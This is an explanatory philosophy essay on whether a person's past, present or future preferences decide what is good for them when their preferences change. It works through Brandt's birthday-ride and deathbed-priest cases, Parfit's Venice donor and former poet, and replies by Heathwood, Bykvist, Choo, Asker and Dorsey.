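# Judging Outcomes by Present or Future Preferences When Preferences Change

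## The question and its terms

People's preferences can change after they have made plans based on them. In March, for example, Maria buys a nonrefundable ticket for a music festival in August. She looks forward to it for months, but when the weekend comes she would much rather stay at home, though nothing stops her from going. Going would satisfy her earlier preference about that weekend, and staying home would satisfy her present one. Philosophers who study well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, disagree about whether the earlier preference, the present one, or both determine what is good for her.

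The same conflict can arise in judging a whole life. Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, describes a man who sets himself goals in his youth, reaches all of them, and in old age looks back with disgust on pursuits he now thinks were vain. He managed his life well by the standard he had when young, but wasted his youth by the standard he has in old age. Anyone assessing his life as a whole has to choose between these standards or find a way to combine them.

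### Hare's three kinds of preference

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more. Some economists use "preference" only for patterns of choice, but in the debate about changing preferences it normally means a state of mind, and writers use it interchangeably with "desire".

The philosopher R. M. Hare supplied the usual vocabulary in *Moral Thinking* (1981), labelling each preference by when the person has it and what time it is about. A now-for-now preference is about the moment at which the person has it, such as Maria's wish in March for a cup of coffee right away. A now-for-then preference is one a person has now about a later time, such as Maria's wish in March to be at the festival in August. A then-for-then preference is one a person will have at the later time about that same time, such as her wish in August to be at home. The last two usually agree, so the difference between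 them often goes unnoticed.

The labels depend on when they are applied. Once August arrives, Maria's wish from March is a past preference about the present. Rønnow-Rasmussen calls this "past-for-now" in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. Preferences can also be about the past, as in his example of wishing today that one had not spent all one's money on the lottery yesterday.

Commentators report Hare's view of these preferences differently. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, presents him as counting only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, which would give Maria's March wish no weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes a remark from the same pages of the book, where Hare says he still believes that "a full account of the matter would assign weight to all preferences". Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences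 in Hare's Theory*, notes a further requirement of Hare's, that people should always have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. If Maria met it, she would care in March above all that she gets in August what she wants in August. Hajdin remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. One can use Hare's labels without accepting his view or this requirement.

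### Desire fulfilment and its rivals

Preferences bear most directly on the goodness of an outcome under the desire-fulfilment theory, the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she desires. A desire is fulfilled if the wanted thing happens and frustrated if it does not, whether or not the person feels anything. Heathwood reports that most defenders think fulfilling a stronger desire brings a larger benefit, but that they agree less on whether fulfilling a longer-lasting one does. They also differ on whether the good thing is the wanted thing itself or the combination of wanting it and getting it. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, grants that the two versions may imply the same level of well-being for any given person.

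Heathwood describes two ways to judge a whole life. One is to add up all the fulfilments and frustrations within it, and the other is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. These can give different answers, since someone may prefer a life with less fulfilment in it. Changing preferences complicate both. To use the first, we need to know whether to count the desires that Maria has dropped, and to use the second, we need to know at what age to ask her.

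Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that a desire can still be fulfilled after the person has dropped it, so dropping it does not make the problem disappear. If fulfilment is just the occurrence of the wanted event, then the event can occur after the desire has gone. He points out that a person may want to give money to Oxfam later on, even if they have become selfish by then, and that people understand what it would be to carry out a deathbed wish. In such cases the person wants the thing whether or not the desire lasts. So if Maria goes to the festival, she fulfils a desire from March and frustrates one from August, and if she stays at home she does the reverse.

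Other theories of well-being avoid part of the difficulty. Hedonists, who hold that only the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience matters in itself, can judge Maria's weekend by how much she enjoys it and ignore what she wanted in March, though what she enjoys depends on her changing tastes. Objective list theorists, who hold that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whatever their attitude to them, can say that those things keep their value when Maria stops wanting them, though such a list may not help much in choosing between a festival and a quiet weekend. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, notes that the difficulty also arises for mixed theories, on which well-being depends only partly on a person's attitudes, whether these are desires, emotions or something else.

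### Three things called preference change

Maria's change of heart could be any of three quite different events.

She may have learnt a fact, for example that the band she wanted to hear has cancelled. She still has the underlying wish to hear the band, and only her belief about how to fulfil it has changed. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, describes a similar case, in which a man boards a train only because he wants to go to Oxford, but the train is the non-stop express to Swansea. Once he learns this, he will want to get off. The standard revision of the desire-fulfilment theory deals with such cases by counting only what a person would want with full information. On that version, Maria's wish to attend a festival without her band never counted for much.

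Her basic tastes may have changed instead. She used to like crowds and loud music and now does not, and she may have no further reason to give. This can be hard to distinguish from learning a fact, because information can cause a change of taste without justifying it. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters may go off them for good. One test is whether the change remains once the information is withdrawn. If the person learns that the oysters did not cause the illness and still cannot face them, the taste itself has changed.

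Some economists have doubted that basic tastes change at all. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that one can explain even addiction and fashion by stable underlying preferences, for euphoria and social distinction respectively, plus changes in what it takes to obtain them. Their argument shows that a model with stable preferences is possible, but not that it describes people's actual psychology. Most philosophers who write about cases like Maria's treat changes of taste as real.

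Full information does not rule out this second kind of change. Bykvist discusses the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to count the attitudes people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Those attitudes can change too, because what an informed and rational person cares about still depends on that person's psychological make-up. One could define ideal attitudes so that they never change, say by stipulating that the ideal person cares only about what is valuable and only as much as it is valuable. But Bykvist says the attitudes would then be redundant.

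Finally, Maria may have changed a value judgement, perhaps because she now believes that festivals of this size ruin the countryside and that nobody should go to them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes this as a change of view about what is worth desiring. He distinguishes it from the many cases in which a desire fades but the person thinks no less of its object. There are far more worthy things than anyone can care about strongly, so people can shift their concern from one to another without judging the first any less worthy.

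Lebon compares changes in taste with changes in values to show why the difference matters. If someone told him that in ten years he would prefer coffee to tea, he would have no reason not to side with the future preference, since people do not much mind which of the two they like as long as they get it. But if people were told that their moral or political views would change, they might not want their future selves to get their way, because they care about the object of these preferences as well as about having them satisfied.

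How one describes a change of values depends partly on whether one thinks any moral claims are true independently of what people value. Moral realists think some are, and moral anti-realists think none are. A realist can call Maria's new belief a discovery or a mistake, as one might a belief about train times, and Parfit considers what follows if moral beliefs can be "straightforwardly true" in this way. An anti-realist can still call the change an improvement, but only by the standard of something people value, perhaps Maria's other commitments. Hare suspected that the dispute between realists and anti-realists was mostly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unpublished paper of his from 1949–50 in which one side calls "a moral intuition" what the other calls "a feeling of approval", while both know that they are describing the same experience.

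Weakness of will is different from preference change, though the two can look alike. Lebon imagines a man who has another drink although he knows that a dreadful hangover will follow, and who would say, if asked, that avoiding the hangover is the better option. He shares this judgement with his later self but fails to act on it.

### Changes that depend on the choice

In the story so far, Maria's preference changes whatever she does. Now suppose that in April she is deciding whether to move from the city to a remote village. If she moves, she will get used to the quiet and come to dislike crowds. If she stays, she will go on loving festivals. Her dislike of crowds is a choice-dependent preference, one she will have only if she takes a certain option. The natural advice to do what she will want at the time no longer gives her a fixed standard, because what she will want depends on what she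 decides.

Bykvist, who sets out a person's attitudes towards different times in a grid, distinguishes attitudes that differ between two dates in one life from attitudes that differ between two possible courses of that life. Attitudes can differ in both ways at once. He also notes that people help bring about some changes and not others. They choose to form a friendship, but someone else decides on their adoption, and no one chooses old age. An unchosen change like ageing can still raise the question of which preferences count, but it doesn't let anyone choose the preferences by choosing the outcome.

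### Comparing the desires of different selves

Writers on this subject often speak of Maria's March self and her August self. These terms refer to Maria at two times and need not imply that she is two people. They are useful because several proposed answers require comparing what the two selves want, and in particular how strongly they want it.

Within a single moment such a comparison is fairly tractable. If Maria in March would give up a concert to attend the festival, but would not give up her summer holiday for it, then her wish to attend the festival lies somewhere between the other two. Across five months there is no moment at which she has both desires and chooses between them. One can write down numbers for each self, but the unit of each scale is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Invented figures show what goes wrong when one adds them up regardless:

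| | Go to the festival | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| March self | 4 | 1 |
| August self | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| August self, same preferences in a unit half the size | 2 | 6 |
| New total | 6 | 7 |

The total is higher for going in the first calculation and for staying in the second, although nothing about Maria has changed. Claiming that her wish in March really was stronger than her wish in August means claiming that there is a right way to line up the two scales.

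It is not obvious what would make one way of comparing the strength of Maria's preferences in March and August the right one. The price she would pay on each date is some evidence, but only if money matters to her equally on both. Her feelings and actions are also evidence, but they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, does not do it, and another who does it without any conscious wish to. It suggests that there may be no answer to which of them has the stronger preference. The same doubt arises if the first person is Maria in March and the second is Maria in August.

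A theorist can avoid comparing the strengths of preferences across times by letting a single moment's preferences decide everything, because a ranking at that moment is then enough. Few proposals do this. Weighing past, present and future desires together requires a common scale, whether the weights are equal or unequal. Even a theorist who consults only then-for-then preferences needs one when a choice affects two later dates, for instance a dull weekend in August and a cheerful week in September. Bykvist's simple model assumes that strengths are fully comparable within and across times, though he says more realistic models can relax this assumption. For most of his argument he needs only the order of the numbers, not the size of the gaps, but that order still ranks preferences held at different times against each other.

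Rønnow-Rasmussen considers what follows if preferences held at different times can be compared and only their strength counts, which he calls treating them "on a par". In his example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister used to oppose a sale strongly, but she has recently changed her mind and now has a weaker preference for selling. If only strength matters, her old preference outweighs her new one, and Tom should keep the house against her present wishes. Rønnow-Rasmussen expects many people to find this questionable.

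How long a preference lasts is a further complication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works out for Hare's theory. If a preference counts twice when two people have it for a day, it seems arbitrary to count it only once when one person has it for two days. One could therefore divide a life into periods in which the relevant preferences are stable, and count those periods the way one counts people. A preference that someone had for many years could then outweigh the one that has replaced it by the time the person has to act.

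## Brandt's birthday ride: can changing desires be added up at all?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that a parent planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could safely ignore this wish. He also described a convinced sceptic who had rebelled against his religious background and for most of his life wanted no priest at his deathbed. When he was dying, the man weakened and asked for one. It is much less clear that his earlier wish can be safely ignored.

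Suppose that at fifty the son would rather have a quiet dinner. In each case, a now-for-then preference then conflicts with the then-for-then preference that has replaced it. Brandt argued that desire-fulfilment theorists have no acceptable rule for such conflicts, and even suggested that the idea of satisfying desires, in the sense moral theory needs, is unintelligible. He concluded that welfare is happiness, although he had defended a desire theory in 1966.

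### The lexicon and the bicycle

Brandt gives the full argument in *Two Concepts of Utility*. He starts with how one would maximise a person's happiness. He defines an experience as pleasant to the degree that it makes the person want, at that moment, to continue it for its own sake. To choose between two acts, we ask how much happier one would make the person than the other at each later moment of their life. We plot the differences on a graph, above the axis where the first act does better and below it where the second does. The act with the larger area is better. Nobody has the information to do this exactly, but it is clear what the calculation would be.

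Brandt then looks for an equally clear calculation for desires. He assumes the planner knows everything the person will want for its own sake at every moment of life, and has a number for how strong each desire is. In his example, he is choosing a present for his son's twentieth birthday, either a Greek lexicon or a ten-speed bicycle. From six to eighteen, the son's desire for the bicycle has a strength of 10 and his desire for the lexicon 0. From nineteen until some time after twenty, his desire for the lexicon is 15 and for the bicycle 5. After that, his desire for the lexicon falls to 1 and his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

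To complete the figures, suppose that the enthusiasm for Greek ends on the son's twenty-first birthday, that he lives to seventy, and that one can add strengths from different years. The totals then depend on which years one counts:

| Desires counted | Lexicon | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Every year from age six | 79 | 385 |
| Every year from the twentieth birthday | 64 | 250 |
| The twentieth birthday alone | 15 | 5 |

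Brandt finds the lifetime total artificial because it makes the value of the gift depend on how many years the son wanted it, including years when he never thought about it. But Brandt concedes that a gift seems better justified if the recipient is glad of it for five years rather than a day, and the lifetime total reflects that.

Ignoring desires from before the birthday fits ordinary practice better. When deciding what to do today, few people consider what they wanted ten years ago, except as evidence of what they want now. But Brandt sees no reason for a desire theorist to treat past and future so differently. A hedonist can ignore past happiness because nothing anyone does now can change it, whereas a present event can still fulfil a past desire. Ignoring past desires also means sending for the priest and giving no weight to the sceptic's decades of conviction, which Brandt expects will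 make some people uncomfortable.

The simplest approach is to go by the recipient's preferences on a single day. Brandt thinks that choosing the day of the decision would attract the most sympathy. He objects that someone might badly want an expensive wedding, both while planning it and on the day, and ever afterwards wish the money had been spent on something durable. It seems wrong to ignore that regret. Letting the person's final judgement at the end of life decide is no better. Someone might be glad of a possession for decades and then, near death, wish intensely for a spartan life of intellectual achievement instead. Brandt does not think this would show that giving them the possession was a mistake.

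After going through these options, Brandt writes, "Perhaps the despised happiness theory is not so bad after all." On that theory, the ride matters only if the son enjoys it, or enjoys looking forward to it or remembering it, and the priest should probably be called. But the theory leaves out many things people want. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows about it, and he finds it hard to accept that such a wish counts only through the pleasure its fulfilment brings him.

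### Counting every desire

Every row of the table gives a definite answer, so the calculations are possible and the trouble lies elsewhere. Bricker works out a complete version of the lifetime rule. At each moment, the person's utility function assigns a number to every life still open or once open to him, according to how much he would favour it at that moment. Bricker adds up the numbers for a life and divides by its length.

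Dividing the total by the number of years lived can change which life ranks higher. Bricker describes a man with incurable cancer who has always thought a final year of deterioration worthless. Suppose that every year he gives 100 to a 51-year life that includes that final year and 101 to a 50-year life that does not. The totals are 5,100 and 5,050, so adding favours the life he has always ranked lower. Averaging gives 100 and 101, which matches his ranking.

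Bricker openly assumes that numbers from different times are on the same scale. Brandt could hardly object, since his happiness graph also compares how strongly a person wants things at different times.

The lifetime rule gives strange results for the ride, however. If the boy wants the ride until he is 49 and then prefers the dinner until he dies at seventy, he wants the ride for 43 years and the dinner for 21. If the two desires are equally strong, the rule favours the ride, even though he no longer wants it at fifty. The sceptic's last wish would likewise count for almost nothing against the desires of his earlier decades, unless it were enormously stronger.

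Bricker accepts that past desires can have this kind of force. In his example, a dying author has lived for the posthumous fame that his masterpiece would bring, but has now sincerely stopped caring about it and prefers not to publish. If asked in his youth to leave the decision to his changed later self, the author would probably have refused, so Bricker thinks his earlier preferences should count. Yet the calculation works equally well without past preferences. Bricker says that one could easily adapt his analysis to leave them out, and then the prudent act is not to publish.

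Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, defends what he calls weak concurrentism, on which a desire counts for the time when the person has it, even if its object belongs to another time. He accepts what this implies about a dying atheist who asks for a priest. He suggests that people may find the implication implausible partly because they experience their present selves much more vividly than they remember their earlier ones. They naturally care more about what is good for them now, but this does not show that acting on that concern produces the most welfare over a whole life. This may explain some of the discomfort about the priest. It explains less of the discomfort about the ride, which seems just as misguided when the man is a stranger and neither his childhood nor his middle age is vivid to us.

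Giving older desires less weight would soften these results, but Sarch replies that one can construct a similar problem case for any discount rate. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's more extreme example, one world contains living people whose wishes for pleasant experiences come true, while another contains no people, only the things its former inhabitants wanted. If past preferences count and only their strength matters, one might have to choose the empty world.

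### Counting only desires held at the time

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, replies to Brandt with a similar case. He imagines wanting rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, until his tastes change to easy listening a week beforehand. He proposes that a person benefits only from getting something while they want it, so the party should have easy listening. By the same rule, Brandt's son should get his dinner and the sceptic should get his priest, because each wants it at the time.

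This rule differs from following whatever the person wants today. Heathwood imagines that he will want pushpin, a children's game, for one more day and poetry for the rest of his life. A permanent supply of poetry is better for him, because it gives him what he wants in each later year. The rule also answers Brandt's complaint about treating past and future differently. It excludes any desire that does not overlap in time with its object, whichever comes first, so it is compatible with temporal neutrality, the requirement to give a desire the same weight whether it is past, present or future.

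A strict version of this view excludes regrets along with lost wishes, so the wedding couple's years of regret do not count against the wedding. Sarch objects to this with Bricker's example of an old man who looks back on his youth with disgust. The man's wish to have lived differently concerns the past, so on the strict version its frustration cannot make his life go any worse.

Heathwood says that his idea of overlap is not perfectly clear for desires about other times, and he prefers another theory, on which welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. On this theory the boy gains from believing that he will have the ride, for as long as he wants it. Once he wants dinner instead, he gains from expecting dinner. An impostor dressed as a priest would do the dying man as much good as a real one, as long as the man did not find out. Heathwood argues that pleasure just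 is this believed satisfaction of desire, and that the best desire theory and the best hedonism are therefore the same theory. If he is right, the most promising answer to Brandt's problem is close to the happiness theory that Brandt recommended. Brandt said that his own view was not strictly a desire theory, but he thought it a mistake to put much weight on the difference.

The strength of a desire at the moment of fulfilment may also be a poor measure of its importance. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, points out that a sudden urge to shout at another driver can be stronger than a moderate wish, held for years, to finish a book. By this measure, a writer whose enthusiasm dipped just before the last page would gain much less than if they had finished the book moments earlier. The desire for a roller-coaster ride has no single strength, since the rider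 may want it strongly at the start, weakly on a steep incline and moderately near the end. Mariqueo-Russell proposes that a desire's average strength and its duration should both affect how much its fulfilment matters.

He designs the proposal to work whether or not desires still count after a person has lost them, but the sceptic's case depends on which is true. If they do count, decades of wanting no priest will easily outweigh a few hours of wanting one. If they don't, the brief request for a priest counts for little, but no other desire counts against it.

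### When the benefit arrives

One argument against counting lost desires is that their fulfilment seems to benefit nobody at any particular time. Suppose the son loses his wish at thirty and takes the ride at fifty anyway. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, sets out philosophers' answers to when he benefits. Some say he benefits when he has the desire, so a ride at fifty would make his childhood go better. Others say he benefits when he takes the ride, although he no longer wants it. Still others say he benefits at one scattered time made up of both periods, but not during either period alone, much as a football match takes place over two halves with a break between them.

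Choo tests these answers on Gary, who at 21 longs to live in Japan. He loses interest in his late twenties, and at thirty his company sends him there. He doesn't mind going, but Choo thinks he gains nothing from getting what he used to want. Choo treats present wishes about the past differently. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. If she did, Choo thinks she benefits at fifty, even if she never finds out.

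On this view, a desire benefits its holder only while the person has it, and only once the wanted thing has happened. In practice, this means ignoring desires held before the event and counting those held from then on, which is one of Brandt's options. Choo's view thus gives a reason for the asymmetry that puzzled Brandt. By the time the son reaches fifty, he has no desire for the ride left to fulfil. The wedding couple's later wish that they had spent the money differently can still count. The sceptic should get his priest, because his old wish doesn't count.

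The argument works only if every benefit has a date. Some philosophers deny this, and Choo sets their view aside because people ordinarily speak of good and bad weeks or years. But that is only a reason to think that some benefits have dates. Someone judging a life as a whole could still say that fulfilling the sceptic's lifelong wish made his life better without making any particular day better.

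### Bykvist's answer

In 2003, Bykvist offered a different reason for disregarding some past preferences. As Sarch explains it, a desire about a certain time counts only if it has "full inside support", meaning it matches what the person wants at that time for that time. A past desire can still count, but not if it conflicts with what the person wants at the time it concerns. Bykvist appeals to respect for people's autonomy at each stage of their lives.

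On this rule the boy's wish for a ride does not count because the man of fifty does not share it. If he did share it, his earlier wishes could count alongside his wish on the day, whereas on the strict version of Heathwood's first proposal only the wish on the day would count. The sceptic gets his priest because he no longer shares his earlier opposition when he is dying. Later regrets also count only if they match what the person wanted at the time, so the couple's wish that they had spent the wedding money otherwise does not count, because they wanted the wedding when it took place. Sarch objects that on this rule too, Bricker's old man is no worse off for his disgust at his youth.

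Bykvist could reply that neither a boy of six nor a man of eighty has the authority to decide how well things go at fifty. This is a principled answer to Brandt, but it also denies authority to the sceptic's earlier wish, which he formed precisely because he feared that he would weaken. Bykvist himself says that preferences expressing ideals do not seem to be conditional on the person continuing to hold them. Dismissing the deathbed request as confused does not settle the matter either, since Sarch points out that the case can be described so that both wishes are fully informed and rational.

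Brandt's charge that the idea is unintelligible therefore fails, because several of these rules are coherent and some have a rationale. His weaker charge, that each rule has consequences that are hard to accept, still stands. Heathwood's, Choo's and Bykvist's rules all handle the ride easily, but only by giving the sceptic's convictions no more weight than a child's whim. A theorist who wants to treat the two differently has to explain what gives a conviction more weight. Strength and duration are not enough, since a whim can be strong and last for years.

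Brandt allows that desire theorists could also apply their theory only where the relevant desires are roughly stable. They could argue that these cases are the most common and important, and that we must learn to live without answers to the rest. But someone deciding whether to telephone the priest still has to choose.

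## Parfit's Venice donor and former poet: desires lost without a change of mind

Brandt's dying sceptic was frightened when he asked for a priest, so he may not really have wanted one. That doubt does not arise in Parfit's cases in *Reasons and Persons*, where someone wants a thing for decades, or throughout his youth, and then simply stops wanting it. He is calm and well informed, and he may think as highly of the thing as he ever did.

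Parfit also differs slightly from Brandt in asking what a person has reason to do, rather than what is good for a person. He argues against the Self-interest Theory, which says that people have most reason to do whatever would make their own lives, as a whole, go best. Combined with the desire-fulfilment theory, it implies that people should do what best fulfils all the desires they have over a lifetime.

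The main rival is the Present-aim Theory, according to which people's reasons depend on what they want or value at the time of acting. In its simplest version, they have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. Another version counts the desires they would have if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit's critical version excludes desires that are irrational in themselves, and its defenders can add that rationality requires certain desires.

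The two theories conflict when people do not yet care about something they will care about later. A woman of thirty, for example, may have no interest in her retirement. On the simplest Present-aim Theory, she has no reason to save for it. On the Self-interest Theory, she should give what she will want at seventy as much weight as what she wants today. Defenders of the Self-interest Theory can appeal to temporal neutrality, the principle that it matters whose desire it is but not when the person has it. Parfit objects that this principle applies to past desires too.

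### The Venice donor

Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that people want the thing only if they will still want it when the time comes. Parfit thinks this is natural for desires that we expect to enjoy fulfilling, because we would not enjoy fulfilling them once they were gone. Maria's wish to attend the festival may be one of these. If so, now that she has lost the wish, staying at home does not frustrate it.

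Other desires do not depend on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his concern will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if she does so after he has stopped caring.

In his main example, Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a preservation fund. Throughout that time, his two strongest desires are that the city survive and that he be one of its saviours. He wants both even if he later stops caring about them. Then he develops a new passion and loses interest in Venice. He has a reason to stop paying, because he could spend the money on things he now wants. Parfit asks whether he also has a reason to continue.

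A Self-interest Theorist who accepts temporal neutrality has to say that the donor still has a reason to keep paying. If the theorist also thinks that long-lasting desires count for more, this reason may be the stronger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor's desires about Venice had a combined strength of 10 for fifty years, and that he has five years left to live. Even if his new passion is five times as strong, multiplying strength by years gives 500 for Venice and 250 for the new passion. The theorist may then have to call it irrational for the donor to stop paying, although he does not want to pay and never will again.

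Those totals compare whole desires, but the donor is deciding only about further payments. After fifty years of giving, he will have helped to save Venice if it survives, whether or not he sends another cheque. Another cheque may also make almost no difference to the city's chances. On this calculation, he has a strong reason to pay only if his remaining payments matter a great deal to the fulfilment of his old desires. That could be so if the fund would collapse without him, but an ordinary donor would have less reason to feel guilty about stopping than the totals suggest.

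The theorist can also reply that the donor may have stopped wanting to save Venice because he decided that it was not worth saving, and that people can reasonably ignore desires that rested on a judgement they now reject. Parfit finds this plausible in most such cases, although it raises a problem about values that people expect to adopt later. But the reply does not cover desires that fade without any change of judgement.

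### The boy who wanted to be a poet

Parfit used his own life as an example. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. As an older man he had no desire to write poems. He didn't think poetry any less important or worthwhile than before, but he now cared about other things.

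The former poet's old desire cannot easily be dismissed. It was not conditional on its own persistence, so losing it did not make it irrelevant. He had not rejected a value judgement it depended on, and for seventeen years it was his strongest desire. If the date of a desire makes no difference to its weight, he has a strong reason to write poems now. Parfit expected most people to find this hard to believe.

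Some desire theorists accept part of the conclusion. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying a desire someone no longer holds affects that person's well-being. Temporal neutrality also requires that the desire count as much as a present one of the same strength, which does not follow from Bruckner's claim.

### Parfit's dilemma

The Self-interest Theorist can either accept that Parfit has a strong reason to write poems, or give up temporal neutrality and let people ignore their past desires. Parfit thinks the second option is more damaging than it looks. If he may ignore his past wish to be a poet because he does not have it now, the theorist must explain why he has to give full weight to the desires he will have at seventy, which he does not have now either.

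The Present-aim Theorist has no such difficulty. On the simplest version of the theory, the wish a man had as a boy and the wishes he will have in old age give him no reason to act, because he does not have those wishes now. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone's desires at every time is also consistent. The Self-interest Theorist requires impartiality between the times in one life but not between people. Parfit argues that this middle position is unstable, because reasons for ignoring other people's desires tend also to be reasons for ignoring one's own desires at other times.

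The simplest Present-aim Theory is consistent, but it still implies that the woman of thirty has no reason to save. Defenders of the critical version could say that rationality requires her to care about her future. They would then need to explain why it does not also require her to care about what she used to want.

The Self-interest Theorist cannot reply that we can affect only the future, because a present event can still fulfil a past desire, as Brandt pointed out. The Theorist can correctly reply that people will suffer later if they neglect their future desires, but this concerns the quality of experience, so it helps a hedonist more than a desire theorist. When Parfit then discusses whether people may care less about distant pains, he assumes that his opponent has given up the desire-fulfilment theory.

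A desire theorist can do better with Heathwood's rule that people benefit from getting a thing only while they want it. Poems written now would not benefit the former poet, because he no longer wants to write them, whereas the young woman's savings can give her things at seventy that she will want then. The theorist can therefore ignore the boy's wish to write poems and still require the young woman to save. But the rule awkwardly implies that people do not benefit when their wishes about what happens after their death are fulfilled.

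### The desires of the dead

People who believe that death is the end still have wishes about what happens after they die. These wishes can't be conditional on their still having them then, since they believe they will no longer exist. Many desire theorists hold that frustrating such wishes can make a life worse. But if a desire counts only when the person still has it at the time it is fulfilled, none of these wishes can count.

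Parfit explored a more generous view, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about the person's own life. Heathwood (2020) explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”* that Parfit introduced this restriction to deal with another version of the stranger on the train. She has a disease, and he wants her to recover. If she does so without his ever knowing, his wish comes true, but it is implausible that this makes his own life go better. Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. A team's win seems good in a fan's life, even though the desire was about the team.

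On the Success Theory, if Parfit had only wanted Venice to survive, a flood that destroyed it after his death would not make his life worse. But if he had spent fifty years trying to save the city, the theory implies that his life's work was in vain and his life went less well than people had thought. Parfit calls both this claim and its denial defensible. He suspects that people who deny it are relying on hedonism, since it is hard to see why else his ignorance of the flood would matter.

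The former poet's desire and the dead donor's are both past, so it seems at first that a theorist cannot ignore one and count the other. Luper (2005), in *Past desires and the dead*, examines an argument of this kind. It starts from the claim, which Luper attributes to Parfit, that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and concludes that it does not matter how events after our deaths affect our desires. Luper replies that the argument relies on a subtle equivocation and does not commit Parfit to this conclusion, though Luper also doubts Parfit's case for the initial claim.

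A person can stop having a desire by giving it up or by dying with it. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) defends the principle, which Luper also endorsed, that frustrating a desire harms its holder if the holder does not in fact abandon it before the time the desire concerns. In Asker's sense, abandoning a desire includes losing it through a subconscious change, so the former poet abandoned his desire, but the donor who dies still devoted to Venice did not.

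Asker supports the distinction with the case of Andy, who wants exactly one poem recited on his eightieth birthday. He first chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought switches to her *On Aging*. Neither wish depends on his continuing to have it. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. If both wishes count equally, his family has no reason to prefer one poem to the other. Yet it seems they should recite the one he chose last, and Asker suggests this is because he abandoned his first choice but not his second.

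The example is good evidence that the replaced wish counts for less, but weaker evidence that it counts for nothing, since giving it a small weight would also leave *On Aging* ahead. It also differs from Parfit's case, because Andy reconsidered and reversed his decision, while the poet gradually lost the desire to write poetry but still admired it. Asker compares an abandoned desire to a promise that the other person has released you from. The comparison fits Andy better, since a person can lose interest in poetry without ever deciding to let his younger self's ambition go.

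Douglas Portmore, whose objections Asker discusses, doubts that abandoning a goal can matter so much. Someone might work hard towards a goal for years, then drop it in a sudden infatuation. On the strict view, they would lose nothing by its failure. We can apply this to two Venice donors who each work for the city for fifty years. The first dies just before the flood. The second lives a week longer, takes up a new passion in that week, and dies before hearing of the flood. On the strict view, the flood makes only the first man's life worse. But both men worked in vain, and on the Success Theory that is why the flood mattered.

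Asker answers that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so it leaves open whether frustrating an abandoned desire can harm a person. This is enough to defend the possibility of harming the dead, which is Asker's aim, but it does not settle the former poet's case.

### Dorsey's claim for past selves

In *Prudence and Past Selves* (2018), Dale Dorsey accepts part of what Parfit expected people to reject. He argues that people can still benefit their past selves and that prudence sometimes requires them to care about doing so. He thinks people can defensibly favour the present and future for some goods, but must be neutral between past, present and future for long-term projects.

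In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen sets out Dorsey's argument. A project such as knitting a sweater requires my earlier and later selves to cooperate. When I begin one, I expect my later self to recognise my effort and help finish it. But I am also the later self of someone who began projects. If I expect my later self to respect my efforts while I ignore those of my earlier self, I am like someone who expects others to return favours but never returns them. Dorsey calls this combination of attitudes "normatively unsavory".

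The argument has some force against the Venice donor. He probably hopes that his new passion will last and that his future self will not throw away what he is now building, although he is about to throw away fifty years of work himself. But his attitudes would be consistent if he pursued the new passion only for as long as he cared about it and asked nothing of his later self. The argument also applies only if there was a project. Parfit says that he wanted to be a poet, which does not imply that he left any work for his later self to finish.

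Kauppinen objects that Dorsey treats the self in two incompatible ways. If the donor's past and present selves are distinct, like two people, the present self may be ungrateful for ignoring the past self's project, but he is not imprudent. If they are one person at different times, the donor does not need an argument about returning favours to explain why he should care about his own past. Kauppinen prefers the second picture. It explains why the past might matter to the donor, but not how much a project matters once he has dropped it.

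Frugé raises another doubt in a review of Dorsey's *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). People who favour the present and future can deny that the combination is unsavoury, on the grounds that their bias makes it rational. Frugé agrees with Dorsey that a long-held project can be worth more than a sudden new preference that conflicts with it, but explains this by saying that the person still values the old project more, having valued it for longer and invested more in it. That may be true of many people who think they have lost interest in their life's work, but it cannot explain why the former poet should write, since by hypothesis he no longer wants to.

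### No weight, or only a little?

Most people find it incredible that Parfit has a *strong* reason to write poems because he once wanted to. This is good evidence that past desires do not have the same weight as present ones, but poor evidence that they have no weight, since a weak reason would be hard to notice among all his reasons to spend the afternoon on philosophy.

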